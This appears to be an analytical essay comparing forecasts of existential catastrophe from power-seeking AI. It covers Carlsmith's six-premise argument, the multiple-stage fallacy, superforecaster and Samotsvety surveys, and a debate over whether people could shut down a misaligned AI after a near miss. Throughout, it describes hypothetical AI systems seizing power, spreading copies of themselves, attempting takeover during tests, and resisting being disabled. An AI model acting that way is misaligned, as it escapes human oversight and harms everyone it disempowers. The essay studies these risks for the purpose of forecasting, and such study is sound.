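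Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. He concluded that societies are too cautious about new technology and would take extraordinary steps against an AI that went wrong. American regulators had suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country had deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster, although doing so could have saved months.

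Both observations can be true, because regulators are quick to halt a visible new product that might harm identifiable people, while governments are slow to prevent a diffuse danger that has not recurred. A misaligned AI would be like the vaccine if it were one firm's product with a clear fault, but more like gain-of-function research if many institutions were building similar systems and each could argue that its own was different. A high-impact failure could take either form, so Covid-19 is limited evidence for any particular figure.

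Kokotajlo shared Soares's low opinion of how civilisation would respond. He noted that much of the optimism about AI depends on suitable warning shots, which could fail to occur in many ways. The anonymous computer scientist thought that people misusing AI could cause incidents that prompt society to protect itself, so defences might improve before any AI sought power on its own.

The reviewers also had different ideas of what they were estimating. Thorstad was sceptical that humans would lose power permanently, and his estimate of 0.5 per cent is a hundredth of the median. Garfinkel could picture everyone being killed, but was unsure what else would count, or whether to imagine one disaster or people giving up a little more control each year.

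In reply to Garfinkel, Carlsmith described the scenarios behind his 40 per cent in more detail than he had in the report. He gave most weight to two kinds. In one, a subset of AI systems gains a decisive strategic advantage and takes nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways within a short period, perhaps less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion. He was more hopeful about slower losses of control, which people would have time to notice. A forecaster who thinks the change would take decades is therefore judging a case that Carlsmith considers less dangerous.

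### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers suspected that Carlsmith's method had lowered his total regardless of the merits of each premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, had originated this complaint and named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, illustrates it with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign for the Republican nomination. The statistician Nate Silver had divided Trump's path to the nomination into stages and arrived at a low probability.

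Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later stages using only what was known at the start of the race. He argued that Silver should have asked how a candidate who had won everything up to March would do in the spring, since such a candidate is almost certainly stronger than forecasters had believed. He added that even people who know the rule find it hard to revise their estimates enough when they are only imagining the victory.

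He also blamed a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. By late March, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance. That implied something like 80 per cent for winning enough delegates and 90 per cent for then surviving the party convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident to a cautious forecaster. Anyone who refuses to go that high can make any event look improbable by adding stages. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so, according to another copy of the article.

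Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5 per cent was mostly a product of the multi-step format. He pointed out that a person who gives each step about 50 per cent, trying to sound reasonably uncertain, gets 12.5 per cent from three steps and about 1.5 per cent from six. Carlsmith's figure lies between the two.

The coincidence is suggestive but weak evidence. Carlsmith's probabilities range from 40 to 95 per cent, and his three-premise version gave nearly the same total as his earlier six-premise one, though by Soares's arithmetic they should differ by a factor of eight. But Carlsmith presumably knew the first total when he worked out the second, so their agreement does not disprove Soares's criticism.

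Three of the reviewers supply a better test, because they gave both a product and some kind of direct estimate:

| Reviewer | Product of the six steps | Estimate by another route |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77% from three steps, which he thought too low |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | "closer to a couple percent" |

All of these reviewers got a lower total when they multiplied six steps. Soares chose his six figures quickly, as a check on himself, and they included 95 per cent for a high-impact failure and 95 per cent for disempowerment. Multiplying those two gives 90 per cent, compared with the 95 he had given when he treated the later steps as one. Kokotajlo, in a comment beneath the collected reviews, said that his real view was more pessimistic than his product, for reasons to do with the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel wrote there that he was surprised by how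 small his own total was, and acknowledged that splitting the argument into steps might have biased it downwards.

This shows that dividing the argument into steps changes the answer, but not which answer is better. Three people, two of whom already believed in the fallacy, are too few to show how large the effect is. An intuitive estimate can be too high, because people often find a detailed story more likely than its separate parts would justify. Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters to compare the two methods.

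No one in this dispute denies the product rule. Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), described Yudkowsky's post as showing a way to "screw up predictive modeling". On that reading, the fallacy is a set of mistakes people make when they assign the probabilities, which they can avoid without giving up multiplying steps.

Carlsmith defended division into steps on similar grounds. Some claims require several separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. The skill lies in dividing an argument where its parts are separate and stating any common cause as its own premise. He thought his argument had at least two such parts (powerful AI arrives, and everyone then dies as a result) and that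 three was close to the minimum.

### A worked example of linked steps

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that half of all possible worlds are hard, perhaps because misaligned systems in them are very good at hiding. In a hard world, people have a 90 per cent chance of failing at each of two steps: preventing severe damage, and then stopping it from spreading to everyone. The other half of worlds are easy, and the chance of failure at each step is 10 per cent. Nobody knows which kind of world this is.

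Viewed from the start, each step looks like an even bet:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A forecaster who multiplies 50 per cent by 50 per cent gets 25. But the steps are linked, because the same hidden fact affects both. The correct way is to work out each kind of world separately and then average:

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41

So the true chance of failing twice is 41 per cent. The forecaster went wrong by using the figure of 50 per cent for the second step without taking account of the first. Out of 100 worlds, 50 suffer severe damage, and 45 of those 50 are hard ones. Once the damage has happened, there is a 90 per cent chance of being in a hard world, and the chance of failing again is:

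0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 gives 0.41, the right answer. Correct conditioning removes the error, however many steps there are. Someone who noticed the problem but adjusted only halfway, from 50 to 66 per cent, would get 33 per cent.

The error grows with the number of steps. With six steps and the same two kinds of world, multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent gives 1.6 per cent, while the correct figure is about 27 per cent.

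Carlsmith defined his figures as conditional probabilities, so the example does not prove that he made this mistake. He would have made it if he had not allowed enough for what $1 trillion of damage implies about the AI and its opponents, and his remark about revising premise 5 suggests that he thought he might have. Raising that premise from 40 to 60 per cent would increase the chance of both later steps from 26 to 39 per cent, and the overall risk from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent. If his 65 per cent for a high-impact failure stayed the same, the chance of both later steps could not exceed 65 per cent, even if premise 5 were certain.

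Links between steps can also lower the probability of a later one. If a terrible accident frightens governments into cooperating, people may be better at stopping an AI after the accident than before it. Aschenbrenner reasons this way. Severe damage is evidence that the defences are weak, but it can also lead people to strengthen them, so a forecaster has to decide which effect is larger.

Soares argued that if the first stages on a list written in advance come true, some underlying force is probably causing them, and the remaining stages become much more likely. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that the force might be a rapid rise in AI capabilities or society's general incompetence at handling danger. But he doubted that all the stages are linked. How hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives, and forecasters link the two mostly because the pessimists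 might be right about the subject as a whole.

### What survival requires

One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post of the report, noted that its headline figure of a 5 per cent risk of disaster by 2070 means about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by then. The commenter thought that was a lot of confidence.

Carlsmith had tried a positive wording in an appendix, but Soares thought it missed his objection. In the reworded argument, humanity still survives if any single premise fails. With six premises at even odds, the chance of survival is 63 in 64, which leaves catastrophe at 1 in 64, as before. Soares wanted a version in which survival requires several things to go right.

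Soares sketched an argument that multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for survival. To survive to 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture in which people take the danger seriously and handle it competently. Giving these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent produces a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own and that he was only showing how the argument feels from the other side.

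Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that none of the three conditions is strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years, for instance, or a moderately competent research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold and has, to invent a figure, a 20 per cent chance when at least one is missing, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 0.38, which is much higher than 22.5 per cent but still far below 95 per cent.

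The list of steps towards catastrophe leaves out any disaster that skips one of them. Carlsmith told Soares that practically every catastrophe scenario includes $1 trillion of damage and full disempowerment. But in his reply to Garfinkel, he pointed out that AI systems could conceivably outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, by building a separate economy and expanding into space faster than humans do. People would then lose control even though premise 4, the $1 trillion of damage, had never come true.

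Lifland thought the report should focus on how humanity could reach a position of safety, rather than on how it might avoid a bad outcome. He compared this to a strategy board game, where good players look for positions from which they can expect to win. In one such intermediate position, the main developers might have agreed to slow down and use safe AI to police the rest. Until the world reaches something like this, every new developer adds another chance for things to go wrong, and he thought that readers who picture a single system trying to take over will underrate this risk.

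Carlsmith thought the question of good futures in general was too broad, since it would include human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. But he accepted that the chance of reaching a state where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity is important, and that the report could have emphasized it more.

The difference matters for anyone who tries to estimate premise 5, which concerns the combined effect of all misaligned power-seeking up to 2070. Imagine that each severe failure has only a 20 per cent chance of ending in disempowerment, and that five of them occur. If nothing changes between them, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

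1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Two reviewers who agreed about the danger of each incident could still give different answers: 20 per cent for a single incident, or 67 per cent for the whole period. If people learned enough from each incident to halve the danger of the next, the figure for the whole period would fall to about 34 per cent. Lifland, who was considering the whole field of developers, gave 80 per cent.

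## Forecasting teams: why superforecasters gave 5 per cent

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked its superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's six premises. These forecasters have a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and most have no professional stake in AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work after the project's first sponsor collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

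Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, reviewed the report on their own in September 2022. They completed nearly the same questionnaire as Aschenbrenner and the other reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other as a team, and more superforecasters added their judgements. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

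### The medians before and after discussion

As before, each figure assumes the premises above it. The last column is the running product of the May 2023 medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Working alone, September 2022 | Final round, May 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems become possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% | 72% |
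| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| All six, as the forecasters gave it | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their final medians for high-impact failure and disempowerment multiply to 1.25 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 26 per cent. So they thought it quite likely that people would be tempted to use dangerous systems, but expected humans to still be in charge in 2070 in almost every such case.

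The median for disempowerment fell from 13.5 to 5 per cent between the two rounds. Discussion may have caused the fall, but the final median also includes people who had not answered in 2022, so it does not show how many of the original 21 changed their minds.

### The spread behind the median

The published individual answers come from the first round. Nine of the 21 put disempowerment at 5 per cent or lower, nine put it at 20 per cent or higher, and three fell in between. Knowledge of AI made little difference, with a median of 13.5 per cent among the AI experts and 10 per cent among the rest.

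Three people matched or exceeded Carlsmith's 40 per cent. The two highest figures, 70 and 50 per cent, came from AI experts who declined to publish their reviews, so readers can't examine the reasoning behind them. The forecaster who said 50 per cent gave only a 2 per cent chance of a high-impact failure, much like the software engineer among Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. The one who said 70 per cent gave that failure a 30 per cent chance, which makes 21 per cent for both steps together. This was the highest combined figure in the group, but still lower than Carlsmith's.

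Some of the answers are inconsistent. One AI expert gave 10 per cent for the last premise but 15 per cent for all six, although all six together can't be more likely than any one of them. Another gave 5 per cent both for disempowerment and overall, which would require every other premise to be certain, but put high-impact failure at 7 per cent.

Both sets of figures would make more sense if these forecasters had switched from conditional probabilities to running totals for the later premises. The first forecaster would then have meant that severe damage happens in 40 per cent of worlds and disempowerment in 15 per cent, which gives a conditional probability of 15 out of 40, or 37.5 per cent. The second forecaster's would be 5 out of 7, or 71 per cent. Making those two changes raises the first-round median from 13.5 to 20 per cent, so with only about 20 answers, two people reading the question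 differently can move the median a good deal. This explanation is a guess from the numbers, and the team discussion may have cleared up any such confusion before the final round.

### Why 1 per cent and not 0.2

The May 2023 medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0021

Yet the group's median for all six premises together was 1 per cent, about five times as high. As with Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, the two numbers can differ even if nobody made a mistake, because each median may come from a different person.

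Multiplying the median forecasts for each step can give a different result from taking the median of the forecasters' own overall probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90 and 20 per cent, a second gives them 20 and 90, and a third gives them 20 and 20. The median for each step is 20 per cent, and multiplying those medians gives 4 per cent. The forecasters' own overall probabilities are 18, 18 and 4 per cent, so their median is 18 per cent.

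The product of the medians can also be higher than the median total. In the first round, the six medians multiplied to 0.9 per cent, while the median total was 0.3 per cent. A difference between the two numbers alone is therefore not evidence that splitting an argument into steps makes the answer too low.

Good Judgment asked about the multiple-stage fallacy directly, adding a question on whether each forecaster's product differed from the probability they would have given without the steps. Most first-round totals match the products, apart from rounding. Of the clear exceptions, three were higher than the product and one was lower, at 12 per cent instead of 16. Two of the three higher totals came from the forecasters who may have been giving running totals. That leaves one unambiguous case in each direction, too few to settle the dispute among Carlsmith's reviewers.

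### The separate figure of 6 per cent

Good Judgment also asked a question that did not use Carlsmith's steps. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board) exists by 2070, will loss of control over it cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200? The group's final median forecast was 6 per cent. It gave AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2070.

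The 6 per cent covers everything that happens after AGI arrives, including whether the systems are misaligned in the first place. It can't be converted into odds for the later links, but it does set a minimum for them. Let A be the event that a misaligned AI acts against its overseers, and B the event that people fail to stop it and catastrophe follows:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(B | A)

The chance that a misaligned AI acts against human control and humanity fails to stop it can't exceed the chance that humanity fails once the AI has acted. Anyone who gives the catastrophe a 6 per cent chance must therefore put that conditional chance at 6 per cent or more, provided that every version of the catastrophe involves both events.

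The medians for Carlsmith's last three premises multiply to only 0.5 per cent. A forecaster could hold both views by expecting most of the danger to come between 2070 and 2200. The questions also use different definitions. Carlsmith noted that, by 2070, the group gave an 80 per cent chance to his capable, planning systems but only 40 per cent to AGI, and he wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. The forecasters may simply not have made their two sets of answers consistent.

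### Why sceptical forecasters expect people to cope

Forecasters might give low figures like these because they trust human defences, or because they expect AI to take a long time to become dangerous. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out which in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debate 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

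The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement, two of which concern the later links: whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how adequately society would respond. Some sceptics thought an AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as intelligence to do severe damage. They also expected a long tail of tasks to still require people, which would make it harder for an AI to do without humans. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many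 large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The sceptics' greatest uncertainties were also related to these links. The questions whose answers would most change their minds tended to be about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. They generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would revise their views in response to real demonstrations. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe, so evidence that would persuade one side would often not persuade the other.

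Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. Someone who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 will give a low probability to disempowerment by 2070, even if they are unsure that people would win a contest with AI. Good Judgment's 5 per cent may partly reflect a similar expectation that AI will take a long time to displace humans.

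The study also defined catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This excludes disempowerment without a collapse, so the 0.12 per cent can't be used as the sceptics' odds of losing control.

Their figure sets no useful minimum for the later links either, since someone could reach 0.12 per cent while believing that any real attempt would probably succeed. The concerned group's 20 per cent is more informative. If it refers mainly to misaligned AI, anyone who accepts it should put the chance of failing to stop such an AI at 20 per cent or more.

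A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out the first point the group itself had made, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Soares had made nearly the same complaint about Carlsmith's format.

### An implied figure for escalation

The study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger contest that the same institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Combining the answers to two of its questions gives a rough estimate of a later step, which neither group estimated directly.

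One asked for the chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. The other asked about human extinction caused by AI. Dividing the second median by the first gives the implied chance that a catastrophe on that scale becomes total:

| Group | More than a tenth of humanity dies | Extinction | Extinction, given the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
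| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The groups' estimates of extinction differed by a factor of eight, but their estimates for the last step were fairly close. On these figures, they disagreed mainly about whether a great catastrophe would begin.

Dividing medians is crude for the same reason that multiplying them is. The starting point is also roughly 800 million deaths, far beyond Carlsmith's first trillion dollars of damage, and the cause could be people misusing AI, so it is unsurprising that 18 per cent is higher than Good Judgment's 5. Participants who doubted that such a catastrophe would become total argued that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to expend the effort to find them. That argument does not apply to disempowerment, because an AI could control the world's industry and armies without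 reaching those people.

### Which questions would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) came closest to asking directly about correction. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about events that would shift their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their opinion.

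The researchers calculated from these answers how informative each question was, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Among the questions they compared, one about AI causing large-scale deaths while the response proved ineffectual scored highest, at 6.34 per cent. The best of the popular AI questions from existing forecasting websites scored 0.28 per cent.

Another high-scoring question was whether, by 2050, developers would have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI that had shown power-seeking behaviour, such as infiltrating important systems or spreading copies of itself. In Carlsmith's terms, this is an expensive attempt at correction. A third question was whether a smaller loss of human control would occur by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5 per cent of adults in some country from voting in a national election.

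These scores measure how much the forecasters expect to learn from an event, not the odds that a response would fail. They suggest that superforecasters would treat a bungled response as one of the most important warnings. The ranking is tentative because it rests on very quick judgements by only eight people.

### Samotsvety's higher numbers

Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates. Lifland, who had put disempowerment at 80 per cent in his review for Carlsmith, founded the forecasting group Samotsvety with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. Its members discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Lifland expected much scepticism, but almost all members gave disempowerment by 2070 at least a 5 per cent chance, and many gave it 10 per cent or more.

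Eleven Samotsvety members later answered a survey. Together they estimated a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, with individual answers ranging from 3 to 91.5 per cent. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave existential catastrophe from AI a 38 per cent chance, about six times Good Judgment's figure for a similar question. Samotsvety's question defined AGI somewhat differently and counted every kind of catastrophe caused by AI, but these differences seem too small to explain a sixfold gap.

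Selection explains part of the difference. Several members joined through social connections with effective altruism, a movement where concern about AI is common. The five who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining gave 14 per cent for takeover and 23 per cent for catastrophe given AGI. Both figures are lower than the full group's, but the catastrophe figure is still nearly four times Good Judgment's.

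The survey didn't ask about the later links separately, and the members didn't have time to write up their reasons. But by the rule above, anyone who gives takeover a 25 per cent chance should put the chance that people fail to stop a misaligned AI once it acts at least that high. Some Samotsvety members are superforecasters, so neither group can claim that forecasting skill leads to its answer.

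### Panels and large surveys

More recent panel questions have focused on when powerful AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports median dates of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters for a demanding definition of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. It also includes forecasts of how long a task AI will be able to complete by 2030. Neither question isolates what happens after a misaligned system begins to act.

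According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that panel's members include leading AI scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at the companies building the most advanced systems. They would be good people to ask about correction, because the question would draw on all of these backgrounds.

Large surveys of AI researchers ask about the outcome as a whole, so they have the same weakness as a single p(doom). In a 2022 survey, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers contacted replied, so the result may also overrepresent people who already worried about the subject.

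In another survey, 36 per cent of researchers who work on language found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Their comments suggested that some had in mind a malfunction that launched weapons, a scenario that involves no power-seeking AI for people to correct.

### What a forecasting record is worth here

Carlsmith lowered his own estimates only slightly in response to Good Judgment's results. He had not found the written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone on long-term questions. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. He gave even less weight to the superforecasters' 40 per cent for the final premise, because whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

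He accepted that the results made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, as they had to if higher numbers from superforecasters would have made him more confident. He also conceded that good forecasters may be best at weighing considerations, a skill that might not show in their written arguments. This weakens his first reason, since the numbers could contain information that the reviews lack.

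People earn the title of superforecaster mostly by predicting near-term politics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they either finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence or forecast very accurately on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical questions. Both groups learn from feedback, because they soon find out whether the events they predicted happened.

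Critics say superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, compared with $65 million for experts. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million to train, though that estimate is uncertain. People who underestimate what AI can do will probably also overestimate the chance of containing it.

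The step from severe damage to disempowerment also depends on how governments, armies and companies react, so a record of forecasting geopolitics should count for more here. An engineer who understands how a model learns may know little about whether rival states would cooperate to shut it down. Superforecasters make mistakes on such questions too. Lifland recalled that a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, they put the chance of no invasion at 84 per cent, while he put it at 55. Both forecasts favoured the wrong outcome, and one event is very little evidence of who is better calibrated.

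The same difficulty would arise with AI. Suppose a high-impact failure occurs and people still hold power in 2070. Carlsmith's original estimate implies a 60 per cent chance of people keeping power after such a failure, and the superforecasters' estimate implies 95 per cent. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally credible should then give the superforecasters' only a 61 per cent chance of being right (95 out of 155). It would take many severe failures to show with confidence which estimate was right.

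### The pull of earlier numbers

Forecasters may also have been influenced by published estimates. The 2022 tournament gave participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5 per cent. The experts' median for extinction was 3 per cent. In a sample of the general public, the median estimate of existential risk dropped from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed how they asked the question. Experts are probably less suggestible, but nobody knows by how much.

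The report that Good Judgment's reviewers were assessing included Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for disempowerment. Anchoring on that number should have raised their answers, so it can't explain their median of 5 per cent. Only one of the 21 reviewers repeated his figure for that step. The final round is harder to judge, because by then the forecasters were working as a team and could influence one another.

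Some forecasters also used Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers. One participant in the tournament thought that about an eighth of his group had done this, and Good Judgment's questionnaire required everyone to do it. Like Carlsmith's forecast, theirs left out cases in which humans lose power without the $1 trillion of damage that one of the steps requires.

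## Individual writers who break their estimates into steps

Two bloggers, Liam Robins and a philosophy writer known as Bentham's Bulldog, have published breakdowns that do not use Carlsmith's six premises. Both include a step for whether people stop a misaligned AI, and neither uses a $1 trillion damage threshold. Each writer has at some point put the overall risk at just under 3 per cent. But given a misaligned AI that nobody has managed to fix, Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a 32 per cent chance that humanity loses, while the figures in Robins's first post implied 79 per cent.

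### Five ways to survive

Bentham's Bulldog gave his estimates in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, would kill everyone if built with present methods. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the danger was serious but thought near-certainty of disaster was unjustified. He listed five things that could each prevent disaster and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

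| What could save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance of disaster so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable aims | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods give them acceptable aims | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The whole chain is:

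0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The last two factors, the later links, multiply to 0.32. His total is low mainly because he thinks developers will probably succeed at alignment, or giving an AI the aims they intended. If both alignment steps were certain to fail, the total would be 28.8 per cent, about eleven times as high. If he kept his estimates for those steps and made the last two certain to fail, it would be only 8.1 per cent.

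The 32 per cent is close to the 26 per cent that Carlsmith's figures give from a similar starting point, but the two cover different periods. Bentham's Bulldog told Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that his first step covers any time until "the very distant future". Harms also wrote a fuller paraphrase of the five steps, which Bentham's Bulldog accepted as accurate. In that version, the outcome given 60 per cent is much more demanding than containing one incident, because people must catch the dangerous systems, shut them down and ban them worldwide, slowing development until researchers have solved alignment.

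### What counts as a near miss

Bentham's Bulldog expects near misses because an AI that could take over the world would have weaker predecessors with broadly similar aims. He would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to world-destroying with nothing in between. He thinks a sufficiently dramatic incident would lead to a ban, and cites the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. If an AI took over a city, he would bet on people shutting it down.

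Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes, so any warning would have to come from a much less capable system, and governments might not see that warning as a reason to stop work on superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this about the final system, but his argument is about the systems that come before it. He also thinks the world's weak response to Covid-19 is a poor comparison, because tightening the rules for existing laboratories is very different from banning a new technology that has visibly killed millions of people.

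Some of his near misses happen before an AI has acted against people in the real world. In one, an AI attempts a takeover inside a test that it mistakes for reality. In another, people examine a model's internal workings and discover that it is trying to kill everyone. His 60 per cent therefore includes some worlds where people act before anything has escaped their control.

This makes 32 per cent too low as an estimate of the odds after a misaligned AI has acted. Suppose, as an invented example, that in 30 of every 100 worlds people discover the problem in tests and ban the technology, and in another 30 they do so only after a real incident. An AI then acts in 70 worlds, and people fail to shut it down in 40 of them, or 57 per cent. Multiplying that 57 per cent by the 80 per cent chance that the AI is able to win gives 46 per cent.

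The 60 per cent figure is also uncertain, because later in the review Bentham's Bulldog describes the chance that warning shots lead to a ban as roughly a coin flip. Using 50 per cent instead would bring the later steps to 40 per cent and the total to 3.2 per cent.

### Harms on shutting AI down

Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog's 60 per cent is wildly overconfident. He lists five things that must all happen for this step to save humanity: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together against it, they have to win, and they then have to maintain a more or less permanent ban on a technology that already exists. Using Bentham's Bulldog's own arithmetic, he points out that if each has an 80 per cent chance, all five will happen only about a third of the time. Replacing 60 per cent with a third would raise the combined probability of the later steps to about 54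 per cent and the total to about 4.4 per cent.

Harms took the 80 per cent from a passage in the review that also calculates the result for 90 per cent, which is 59 per cent. His illustration therefore differs from the original estimate because it gives each condition 80 per cent instead of 90. The higher number may be reasonable, because the conditions are linked. For example, governments that have joined forces against an AI must already have noticed it. Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, but his own list is open to the same objection.

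One commenter replied to Harms that disaster requires many things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. That is true of the five steps taken together, but it doesn't support the 60 per cent for this step, because a lasting worldwide ban requires several things to go right.

Harms's better argument is that people may not react strongly enough. He accepts that there will be a period when AI is frightening but not yet able to take over, and says he is already frightened himself. But he questions whether enough people will be frightened enough to stop the work in time. He doubts, for example, that the investor Marc Andreessen will ever want a global ban. He also dismisses the comparison with Chernobyl, because many countries kept their reactors and some are building more.

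Harms asked Bentham's Bulldog for the smallest incident that might be enough of a warning. Bentham's Bulldog suggested perhaps the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise. Harms replied that some AI systems already commit crimes knowingly, and guessed that Bentham's Bulldog would not count cryptocurrency scams. If people demand a worse incident each time one occurs, they may never agree that the decisive warning has come. But a murder would be far harder to dismiss than a scam, so we can infer little from existing AI crimes about how people would react to a murder.

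Harms expects governments to respond to something like an AI-designed biological weapon by shutting down civilian research and spending heavily on state-controlled programmes to beat their rivals. A forecaster asked only whether governments would "respond strongly" could count this as a success, even though it would increase the danger.

### Which world the 32 per cent describes

Harms also objects that the shutdown step comes after the step in which people build superintelligent agents, which he says requires an AI strong enough to count as a superintelligence but weak enough for people to catch. He would rather treat a ban after a warning shot as one of the ways nobody builds a superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog's 10 per cent chance that nobody builds one already includes the possibility of a global ban.

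Moving the shutdown earlier would not change the 2.6 per cent, provided that nobody counted the same ban twice, but it would change the odds for the later steps. If every near miss came from a weaker predecessor, 32 per cent would be the chance of disaster while people were still developing the dangerous system. Once a misaligned superintelligence existed, the shutdown step would already have failed, and the chance would be 80 per cent. The review describes near misses as happening before the AI "reaches full capacity" but does not specify how close to full capacity, so it is unclear which reading is right.

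The estimates for different steps also rely on some of the same evidence. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about alignment partly because researchers can read a model's written reasoning, examine its internal workings and test whether it misbehaves in staged situations. He also expects some of these methods to produce near misses. But the shutdown step matters only if alignment has failed despite these methods. They may have revealed a problem that nobody could fix, which would make a warning likely, but if they revealed nothing, they probably won't produce a near miss either. Bentham's Bulldog says he took the failure of earlier steps into account, but he does not explain how much this changed his 60 per cent estimate.

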